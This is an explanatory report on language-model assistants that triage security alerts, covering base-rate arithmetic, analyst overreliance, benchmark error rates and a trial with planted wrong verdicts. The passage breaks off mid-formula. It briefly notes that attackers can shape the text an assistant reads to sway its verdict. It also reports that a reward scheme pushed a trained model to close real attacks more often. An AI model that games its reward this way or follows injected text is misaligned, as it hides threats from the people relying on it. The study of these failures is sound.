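# Analyst Overreliance and the Cost of Wrong Language-Model Verdicts in Security Alert Triage

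## How alerts are triaged and how a wrong verdict gets through

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks. Detection software sends the team alerts, which are automatic notices of activity that might be part of an attack, such as a laptop running a program that resembles known malware, or someone logging in to the payroll system from a country where the company has no employees. The software generally either compares activity with stored patterns of known attacks or learns what is usual for a user or machine and reports departures from that. Harmless work is often unusual too, so someone has to decide what each alert means.

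Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for fuller investigation. SOCs commonly have three tiers of analysts, with Tier 1 handling triage. For the payroll login, the Tier 1 analyst checks whether the employee is travelling, whether the address belongs to a commercial VPN service, and what the account did next. If the employee is at a conference in Lisbon and only opened a payslip, the analyst closes the alert. If the account changed the bank details of forty colleagues, the analyst escalates it. This information is spread across different systems and takes time to gather. *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), written by security practitioners at the software companies Figma and Webflow, cites a Microsoft and Omdia report that gives an average of 10.9 consoles per team.

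A language-model assistant gathers some of the surrounding records and writes a summary, a verdict (malicious or benign) and a rationale. The analyst reads this write-up before the raw records, or instead of them. An assistant that chooses its own searches is called an agent. A SOC can also switch on automatic closing, which closes alerts the assistant judges benign without a person seeing them. Badlani and Bansal recommend moving to automatic closing slowly. The agent first runs in "shadow mode", where it only makes recommendations, and the team compares these with its own decisions. It then gains authority to act on one alert type at a time, once its accuracy on that type passes a threshold the team set beforehand.

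Estimates of how many SOCs work this way vary widely. Vectra AI, which sells an AI triage product, surveyed 1,450 security professionals. According to the Dutch-language technology news site Techzine, 95% of their teams use AI agents or assistants to some degree, though AI carries only 17% of the workload on average. The analyst firm Gartner put "AI SOC Agents" at 1 to 5% market penetration in a 2025 estimate quoted by Badlani and Bansal. The figures probably differ because the survey counted any use of AI, even a chat window that summarises alerts, while Gartner was sizing a narrower class of product.

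### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The assistant can be wrong in two directions. A miss, or false negative, is a real attack that it judges benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that it judges malicious. Suppose that 10,000 alerts arrive and 20 of them are real attacks, and that the assistant recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. (These rates are illustrative and describe no particular product.)

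| | Judged malicious | Judged benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 (false alarms) | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the assistant judges malicious: 18 of 20, or 90%, which leaves a miss rate of 10%. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct: 18 of 218, or about 8%. So an assistant whose verdicts are right 98% of the time is wrong in eleven out of every twelve cases where it reports an attack. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 499 to 1, and 2% of a very large pile swamps 90% of a very small one. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A program that called every alert benign would score 99.8%.)

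With base rate *b*, recall *r* and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the assistant flags, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about the detection software of his day in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records involve an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion must flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its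 alarms are real.

Recall has little effect on precision here. When Axelsson lowered recall from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm setting, precision fell only from 66% to 58%. Likewise, in the table, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the share of harmless alerts that are flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson counted raw audit records, whereas triage deals with alerts, which are what remains after detection software has discarded nearly all of those records. The base rate an assistant faces is therefore the precision of the detectors upstream of it, which varies by SOC and alert type. If 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts were attacks, the same assistant would produce 900 correct malicious verdicts and 180 false alarms, a precision of 83%, and would miss 100 attacks. A precision figure measured in one SOC does not carry over to another,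 even if recall and the flagged share of harmless alerts stay the same.

An assistant with 8% precision is still useful, because it turns a pile in which one alert in 500 is an attack into a smaller one in which one in twelve is. Analysts may not keep taking the smaller pile seriously, though Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He believed that low precision would "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to check them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

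The phrase "false alarm rate" can be ambiguous in this literature. Axelsson defines it as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm (2% in the table), but he also uses it for the share of alarms that are false (92% in the table).

Of the 9,782 benign verdicts, 9,780 are correct, which is 99.98%. Axelsson calculated the corresponding figure for his installation and saw no cause for concern in it. That is fair as arithmetic, but nearly all of the 99.98% comes from the base rate, since an analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time. There are about 4,900 benign verdicts for every miss, so a reviewer who carefully rechecked 50 a day would find a miss roughly once in a hundred working days. On the remaining days, the reviewer would find that the checking had been unnecessary.

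### What the analyst does with the verdict

Where a person still decides, the outcome depends on the analyst as well as the assistant.

| | Analyst agrees | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | Correct decision | The analyst adds an error that the assistant had avoided |
| Assistant wrong | The error goes through | The analyst catches the error |

The harm from a triage error depends on its direction. An analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict or rejects a correct malicious one closes a real attack as harmless. The opposite errors, accepting a wrong malicious verdict or rejecting a correct benign one, waste hours of investigation on harmless activity.

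Overreliance means accepting a wrong verdict when the analyst could have found out that it was wrong. If an intruder used a stolen password and the logs show nothing that distinguishes the intrusion from ordinary work, an analyst who agrees with "benign" is mistaken but has not overrelied, because further checking would not have revealed the error. Better logging might help in that case, but a warning to be sceptical would not. If the analyst could have opened the record of forty changed bank accounts with one click, accepting the verdict was overreliance.

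The opposite fault is disuse, in which people neglect a tool that works well. In *Humans and Automation* (2024), Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday argue that trust should follow performance, so that analysts use good tools and are wary of inconsistent ones. This is sensible but hard to do, because attacks are so rare among alerts that an analyst rarely sees enough misses to know how well the tool detects them.

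This also makes agreement rates a poor way to monitor analysts. In the example, someone who agrees with every verdict is right 98% of the time, so a careful analyst and one who accepts every verdict without checking would both have high agreement rates in the logs. The only way to tell them apart is to measure how often they agree with verdicts known to be wrong, so researchers have to plant errors.

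Analysts seem to have little interest in arrangements where a machine proposes and a person confirms. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be handled either entirely by people or entirely by automation. The survey measured stated preferences, so it does not show how analysts behave when they are given a verdict.

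### Commission, omission, complacency and automation bias

Two terms from research on cockpits and control rooms describe how an error gets through. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the assistant labels a harmless login malicious and the analyst locks the employee out. An error of omission is failing to look because nothing prompted the analyst to, as when an attack produces no warning and nobody opens the logs.

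Alert triage blurs the line between errors of commission and errors of omission. When the assistant wrongly calls an alert "benign" and explains why, an analyst who closes the alert commits an error of commission by acting on that advice. But the harm is that of an omission, because nobody investigates further. If the software closes the alert automatically, the error is simply an omission, since no person receives the advice. The same miss can therefore involve either kind of human error, or none, depending on a software setting.

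Automation bias and complacency are related states of mind rather than errors. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. Complacency is paying less attention to an automated process because it usually works. According to Wickens, Clegg and colleagues in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance. An analyst who has seen several thousand correct benign verdicts in a row is in the same position.

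Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They noted that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed a model that links them through attention. They found that complacency occurs when operators handle several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On that account, complacency is partly a result of workload, and a Tier 1 analyst with a full queue works in conditions close to those that produce it.

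Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles and kept 48 for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, which describes over-reliant analysts as failing to seek information that would confirm or contradict the tool. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) describes operators who over-rely on a system even though contradictory information is present. More time or a better screen might help an analyst who never opens the login record, but an analyst who reads the record and explains it away has weighed the evidence and still accepted the tool's verdict.

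The review also remarks that false negatives "cannot be afforded" and that tools should therefore compete on low false-alarm rates. Taken literally, this would require a detector with no misses and few false alarms, which no detector offers. Any given detector can miss fewer threats by flagging more alerts, but this raises its false alarms, so a SOC that wants fewer of one has to decide how many of the other it will accept.

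### The work without an assistant

An assistant's errors should be compared with what SOCs do already, and SOCs report leaving many alerts unaddressed. Respondents to the Vectra survey reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, and said that 63% go unaddressed. They still spent an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage, and 69% worried every week that they were missing a real threat among the alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the security training institute SANS whose summary names no sponsor, reports more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half going uninvestigated in many organisations. It also cites the SANS 2025 SOC Survey, which found that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace.

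At least one source of these figures, Vectra, has an interest in them, because it sells products meant to relieve alert workload and benefits when the number of neglected alerts is large. The figures are also hard to reconcile. A team that handles 36% of 2,992 alerts in 2.5 hours spends about eight seconds on each, so either the hours are per person, the team closes most alerts in bulk, or respondents were guessing. And since 95% of the teams in the survey already use some AI, its numbers do not describe a SOC without an assistant. It seems safe to say that a large share of alerts gets no human attention, but no conclusion should depend on whether that share is 63% or 45%.

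If teams left a random 63% of the 10,000 alerts above unread, about 13 of the 20 attacks would go unopened. The real number should be lower because teams read the alarming alerts first, but how much lower depends on how well severity labels track real attacks. The assistant in the example missed only two. This difference is the best argument for using an assistant, and it holds even for one with unimpressive recall, provided that analysts do not start trusting it on the alerts they used to read properly.

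Analysts also misjudge alerts they do open, but the surveys count unread alerts and not wrong judgements. Tilbury and Flowerday note in *Humans and Automation* that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts, but such reports don't provide a rate. Unlike an attack that someone has closed as benign, an unread alert stays in the records as unread, so an investigator who comes back a week later knows that nobody has ruled it out.

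## How often assistants are wrong, and in which direction

The assistant in the worked example missed 10% of attacks and flagged 2% of harmless alerts. In tests published in 2026, the headline figures range from 3% to 70% of attacks missed and from under 1% to 27% of harmless alerts flagged. These figures describe the assistants' verdicts before any analyst has accepted or overridden them. Some of the spread reflects real differences between assistants, but much of it comes from how the researchers built the tests.

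### Attack alerts that the assistant closes

An alert rarely contains enough to settle what happened, so an assistant has to decide what to look up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers, at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, replayed four days of public logs with labelled attack events through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. (A SIEM, or security information and event management system, is the searchable store where a SOC keeps its logs and alerts.) Detection rules fired on an intruder's scans of a web server and on ordinary mail logins and software updates. The researchers sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The assistant received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding logs, and had to escalate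 or dismiss the alert.

They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all running on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. (The rates for ReAct and Self-Refine below follow from the study's totals.)

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | One pass with up to three searches | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | about 52% |
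| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct runs and a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 70.2% |

Most of the errors were attacks dismissed as harmless. Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 attack alerts, while its published scores imply that it escalated only about one harmless alert. No method flagged more than 7% of harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks.

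One intrusion usually sets off several alerts, so a SOC can still detect the attack if an assistant closes some of them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, therefore counted attacks as well as alerts. Canale simulated a 200-person company with systems modeled on those Google has publicly described, then injected attacks and harmless activity that resembles them. One two-day run produced 114 alerts to score, 65 of them from attacks. A Gemini model read each alert with up to 25 underlying events and some details of the people and devices involved. The system closed any alert the model judged benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

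| | Before the model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision of the remaining queue | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Alerts closed despite showing an attack | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms. An analyst opening the queue afterwards would find far fewer false alarms and no sign of the 12 or 17 attacks the model had also closed. These counts come from a single run, and the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of its size. But Canale's simulation logs every system completely, so a real SOC with gaps in its logs would probably give the model less evidence.

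### Why assistants close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the misses.

Agents treat an empty search as evidence that an alert is harmless. But a search for other activity from a suspicious address can return nothing because the time window was too narrow or the search term was wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. On harmless alerts, whether the searches returned anything changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

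Across the five methods, dismissing an alert when the investigation found no records was right about 82% of the time, with 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attack alerts. In a SOC with fewer attacks, it would be right more often, and the errors would be harder to notice. Empty searches explain only some of the misses, as the other 391 came after at least one search had returned something. The evidence was generally within reach, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one method.

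Self-review also introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct dismissals into false alarms, whereas Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new record and was reinterpreting the same material. A vendor's promise that the assistant "checks its own work" is therefore not evidence of fewer misses.

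The agents also searched for no more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closing is riskier because nobody may look again. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods retrieved less before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. This may be partly because an agent stops once it finds incriminating evidence, but none of the five designs required a fuller search before closing.

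Canale's results count against two simpler explanations for the errors, invented evidence and random variation alone. No answer cited an event that was absent from the alert. A repeat run gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts that the model read, including those from the warm-up period, though Gemini 4 did vary in later experiments. Missing context did matter, as the share of attacks that survived flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21% when Canale removed the details of people's roles, working hours and devices.

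Training can push a model towards closing too. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, first on correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. The reward gave +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack, and it gave +0.5 for sending an attack to a person and 0 for sending a false alarm to one. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the expected rewards are

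$$\text{close} = (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p, \qquad \text{send to a person} = 0.5\,p$$

The reward therefore favours closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being a real attack. On attack types absent from training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. Canale hypothesises that the reward caused this increase but could not test this directly. A fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results, while a second round of training on correct answers cut wrong closures to 13%.

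Attackers can also influence some of the text that an assistant reads, and through it the verdict.

### What lowers the miss rate

An assistant does much better when it has to gather evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four models on an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", together with a short statistical overview of the logs. In the bare condition, the model had to answer malicious, benign or uncertain from these alone. In the structured condition, the model chose from prepared database queries and keyword searches in one call, summarised the results in a second, and gave a verdict or requested one more round in a third. Each model ran 100 times per condition on half an hour of logs containing an attack, and another 100 times per condition on half an hour without one.

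Without the structured investigation, no model called the attack malicious. Of 400 answers, 264 were "uncertain" and 136 were "benign". Gemma 3 gave 100 of the "benign" answers, and it answered "benign" whatever the input. With the structured investigation, 370 of 400 runs ended in the correct verdict and only 7 in "benign". The study counts "uncertain" as an error in its accuracy figures, but an uncertain alert goes to a person, so only the "benign" answers are misses.

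With structure, GPT-5-mini identified the attack in all 100 runs, but it labeled the harmless logs "uncertain" in all 100, so it would have closed no alerts. Claude 3 Haiku cleared the harmless logs in 89 of 100 runs and never labeled the attack benign.

These percentages measure how consistently a model answers one question, since the hundred runs all concern the same half-hour of logs. The model also had instructions to look for repeated login failures, and the logs contained 286 of them against one account. The study shows that a model without evidence cannot triage, which matters for products that are little more than a chat window next to the alert. Its results can't be used to estimate how often a structured assistant would miss other kinds of attack.

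Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to counter the three patterns they had found. It works on an alert in rounds.

1. A model in the role of Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round. An ordinary program runs them and records in a ledger whether each returned records, returned nothing or failed. An empty search that does not establish a harmless explanation counts as an open gap.
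2. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. A separate call to the model, the Adversary, receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if some specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. Another call, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the objection. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires either a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or a search complete enough to justify closing. If an important gap remains, the Judge names it and orders another round, up to three in total.

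On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 harmless ones. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. AIDA took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

The Adversary and the Judge, the most distinctive parts of the design, do not explain the fall in misses. With GPT-4.1, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. Every case ended in its first round. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. The extra roles reduced false alarms from five to one, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

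The improvement must therefore come mostly from the Strategist's instructions and how it receives its search results. The instructions tell it that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, that finding no supporting events does not show an alert is harmless, and that it should try other search terms before giving up. Tsegai and colleagues do not report testing Direct-Prompt or ReAct with these instructions, so a SOC might get much of the benefit by rewriting a prompt.

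The choice of model matters at least as much. With AIDA's design unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts, and Gemma4 31B missed none but raised many more false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1.

Canale instead limited what the model may decide. In the full pipeline, alerts with a high risk score or a rare, severe signal go straight to analysts, and the model may close the rest only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Over three simulated runs, the detectors caught 127 attacks, and 102 of these would have reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdicts, and it lost none of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity in these runs, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.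 On three fresh runs, it lost four attacks.

### How easy the tests were

AIDA's 3.1% is less impressive given the make-up of its benchmark. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server had rejected as faulty, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated everything from these two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures.

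AIDA did not have the labels, but its designers calibrated its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. Those instructions mention reconnaissance and scanning as cases where the alert's own text may be the only signal. Scanning for hidden directories and WordPress weaknesses accounts for 220 of the attack alerts. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but gaining privileges is a much more serious step than scanning a public web server.

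Results from a second scenario in the same family of datasets are somewhat reassuring. The scenario includes password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts (6%) came from attacks. With the same instructions, AIDA missed one of the 20. In that case, a search of the logs for a web address returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed on the wrong verdict. With so few attack alerts, this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in four.

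The best reported figures on a larger set of attacks come from *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), in which Amazon Web Services tested its own agent. The team turned 129 past incident patterns into 794 test cases by acting out attacks and harmless administrative work in real cloud accounts. A language model generated variations on the patterns, and security engineers reviewed them. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, wrongly keeping 85 of 319. It was more likely to keep a false alarm than to miss an attack, the opposite of the five methods on ALERT-BENCH.

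The construction of the cases helps with both figures. The engineers discarded about 15% of the variations, either because the sequence was unrealistic or because it left too little forensic evidence. Every harmless case likewise had to contain clear evidence that it was harmless. Attacks that leave faint traces are the ones an assistant is most likely to miss, and the benchmark filters some of them out. The rejection figure has a further problem: the rates given for the four categories of attack average to about 68.6%, which would mean about 100 false alarms and not 85. (The corresponding average for attacks does match the headline.)

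Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with human analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. No analyst worked through the benchmark. They attribute the human ranges to "SOC operational data" without giving the number of analysts or alerts, or explaining how missed attacks were identified, which is the hardest part because nobody keeps a list of wrongly closed attacks. The comparison does not show that the agent outperforms people, and if 68.6% is the correct figure for the agent's rejection rate, it is just below the human range for false alarms.

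### Which figures carry over to another SOC

Attacks made up far more of the alerts in these tests than in the worked example, so the precision figures are higher than they would be at the worked example's base rate of one attack in 500 alerts. The last column below recalculates precision at that base rate, using each system's error rates.

| System | Attack alerts in the test | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 500 |
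|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 18% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 95% | about 14% |
| Gemini 4 triage (Canale) | 57% | 36% | 10% | 88% | about 1% |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 60% | 2.9% | 27% | 84% | under 1% |

In a SOC with 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks, Amazon's agent would find about 19 of the attacks and send them to analysts along with about 2,660 false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm each cause.

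Error rates vary with the type of alert and what the assistant can see. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave agents the relevant files and assumed they were intact and accessible, which removes much of the searching that went wrong on ALERT-BENCH. They also found that newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than older ones on the harder incident-analysis tasks. The 40–70% miss rates come from GPT-4.1, so a current model may do better with the same five methods, but nobody has published that comparison.

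Studies on real alerts should carry over better, but they have their own problems. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses investigation records from working SOCs. Four of its seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 24.9% for a single agent with search tools and 14.2% for several cooperating agents. It gives no miss rate, and its definition of the false-positive rate counts wrong "non-actionable" verdicts, which fits misses better than false alarms. A SOC can't use such a figure until the vendor says which error it measures.

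Comparisons between methods on the same alerts carry over to other SOCs better than error rates do. In most SOCs, an assistant will probably do better with evidence than without it, and a search that returns nothing will probably be a weak reason to close an alert. A SOC has to measure its actual miss rate on its own alerts, broken down by alert type.

An error rate measured on an organization's own alerts can go out of date. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tuned an assistant's written instructions at the Chinese technology company Baidu, using 100 past alerts for each of four alert types and accepting only versions that missed none of the attacks among them. Tuning raised accuracy on one type from 22% to 91%. On 150 later alerts of each type, recall stayed at 100% for three types but fell to 80.7% for the fourth. The labels came from the analysts' own decisions, so if the assistant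 dismissed an attack that the analysts had wrongly closed, the dismissal would count as correct. One of the later sets contained only five attacks, and an assistant that misses a third of attacks would still catch all five about one time in eight.

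## A trial that planted wrong verdicts in front of analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, planted wrong verdicts in a trial with 167 professional security analysts to see how often they would accept them. The trial used an agent that Microsoft, Bono's employer, sells.

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to give up a password or open a harmful file. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and each report raises an alert. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Phishing Triage Agent examines the text, links, attachments and screenshots of a reported email, then writes a verdict with an explanation. It marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it if it judges the email harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. The trial paper calls this form of automatic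 closing the "resolve-benign protocol".

### How the trial worked

Bono's team drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so the team planted ten misses and five false alarms for analysts to catch. To make a miss, they took a phishing email, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious, and attached the kind of explanation the agent gives for a harmless email. For example, a phishing email impersonating Microsoft 365 carried the explanation from a harmless Microsoft 365 email. The team checked that no detail in the borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the phishing email.

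Each analyst judged 25 emails, in this mixture:

| | Agent's verdict: malicious | Agent's verdict: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 4 | 1 (planted miss) |
| Harmless | 1 (planted false alarm) | 19 |

The agent therefore appeared to have 80% recall and 80% precision, which the paper describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples.

Random assignment put each analyst in one of three groups:

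- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the five emails with malicious verdicts first and the other twenty afterwards. The verdict appeared on the task screen, and the explanation was in a text file.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

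For each email, analysts in every group could open a folder containing a screenshot, the raw text, a list of links, images of the linked pages, and attachments made safe. They then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back. Everyone judged all 25 emails, so nobody in the trial worked with automatic closing. The paper's results for automatic closing were calculated by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

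The Aware group was also told that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its non-malicious ones about 95%. Both figures matched the queue exactly (4 of 5 and 19 of 20). An analyst who took them literally would have expected one phishing email among the twenty the agent had cleared.

Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for each phishing email and one point for each harmless email they identified correctly. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed and ranked everyone by the result. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort $35.

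Under this scoring, if an email has probability *p* of being phishing, answering "malicious" earns 4*p* points on average and answering "non-malicious" earns 1 − *p*, so analysts should flag any email with more than a 20% chance of being phishing. According to the stated accuracy, an email that the agent has cleared has a 5% chance. Unless the analyst finds something suspicious in it, the highest-scoring strategy is to agree with the agent quickly.

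### What analysts did with the verdicts

The control analysts saw no verdicts, so their results show how hard each kind of email was without help.

| Email | Agent's verdict | What the table counts | With the agent | Without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious | Found | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | Wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
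| Harmless | Benign | Correctly cleared | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Phishing | Benign (planted error) | Missed | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working alone. Each analyst saw one planted miss, so these rates represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. With samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

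The 17% is roughly the share of planted attacks that analysts would have missed anyway. The other 29 points are overreliance as defined earlier, because these analysts had the same evidence that let most of the control group recognise the attack.

Correct benign verdicts reduced false alarms. Analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails without the agent and 14% when they saw its verdict, a difference of about four false alarms per analyst over 19 emails.

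Both effects could come from a single change, in which analysts who see a benign verdict need more evidence before they flag anything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It measures the ability to tell them apart as

$$d' = z(\text{share of attacks flagged}) - z(\text{share of harmless emails flagged})$$

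where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent cleared, this gives 1.3 without the agent (83% and 35%) and 1.2 with it (54% and 14%). The analysts were about equally good at telling phishing from harmless mail in both groups. Those who saw the verdict simply flagged less.

Some of that caution is reasonable, because an email the agent has cleared is less likely to be phishing. An analyst with this ability who believed the 95% figure and cared only about points would have missed about 70% of the planted attacks. Under the trial's pay scheme, a missed attack is only four times as bad as a false alarm. On the trial's figures, showing the benign verdicts avoided about 14 false alarms for every extra attack missed. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is fifty times as bad.

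Wrong malicious verdicts made no significant difference. Among analysts who saw one, 54% flagged the harmless email, compared with 48% of the control group. Bono concludes that analysts do not "rubber-stamp" malicious verdicts, but the comparison is too small to rule out an increase of about 25 percentage points. The harmless emails also seem to have been confusing to begin with, since about half of the analysts working alone flagged them.

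The time data offer some support for Bono's reading. Analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on malicious emails, which suggests that they examined them. The paper's time table labels these averages as seconds, with 2.8 for the Aware group and 1.9 for the control group, but the units are almost certainly minutes, and the "full corpus" row is the time for the whole queue. Two seconds is too short to open a folder and read an email. In minutes, five malicious emails at 2.8 and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50, close to the table's 50.5 for the "full corpus". The control group's figures add up in the same way, to about 57.

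The order of the emails may explain the extra time instead. The Aware group saw most of its phishing emails at the very start, when people are still learning a task, whereas the control group saw them throughout the session. The Blind group's times could settle this, since it had the same order as the Aware group without the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report them.

### The productivity figure and what it leaves out

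The paper's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. The difference was much smaller in the work that analysts actually did. They found 4.1 of the 5 phishing emails both with and without the agent, taking about 50 minutes with it and 57 without. That is roughly 1.1 times as many per minute with the agent, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant.

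The 6.5 comes from a formula that assumes automatic closing. Let *p* be the share of reported emails that are phishing. For analysts without the agent, the number of attacks found per minute is

$$\rho_{\text{control}} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p\,T_{m} + (1-p)\,T_{b}}$$

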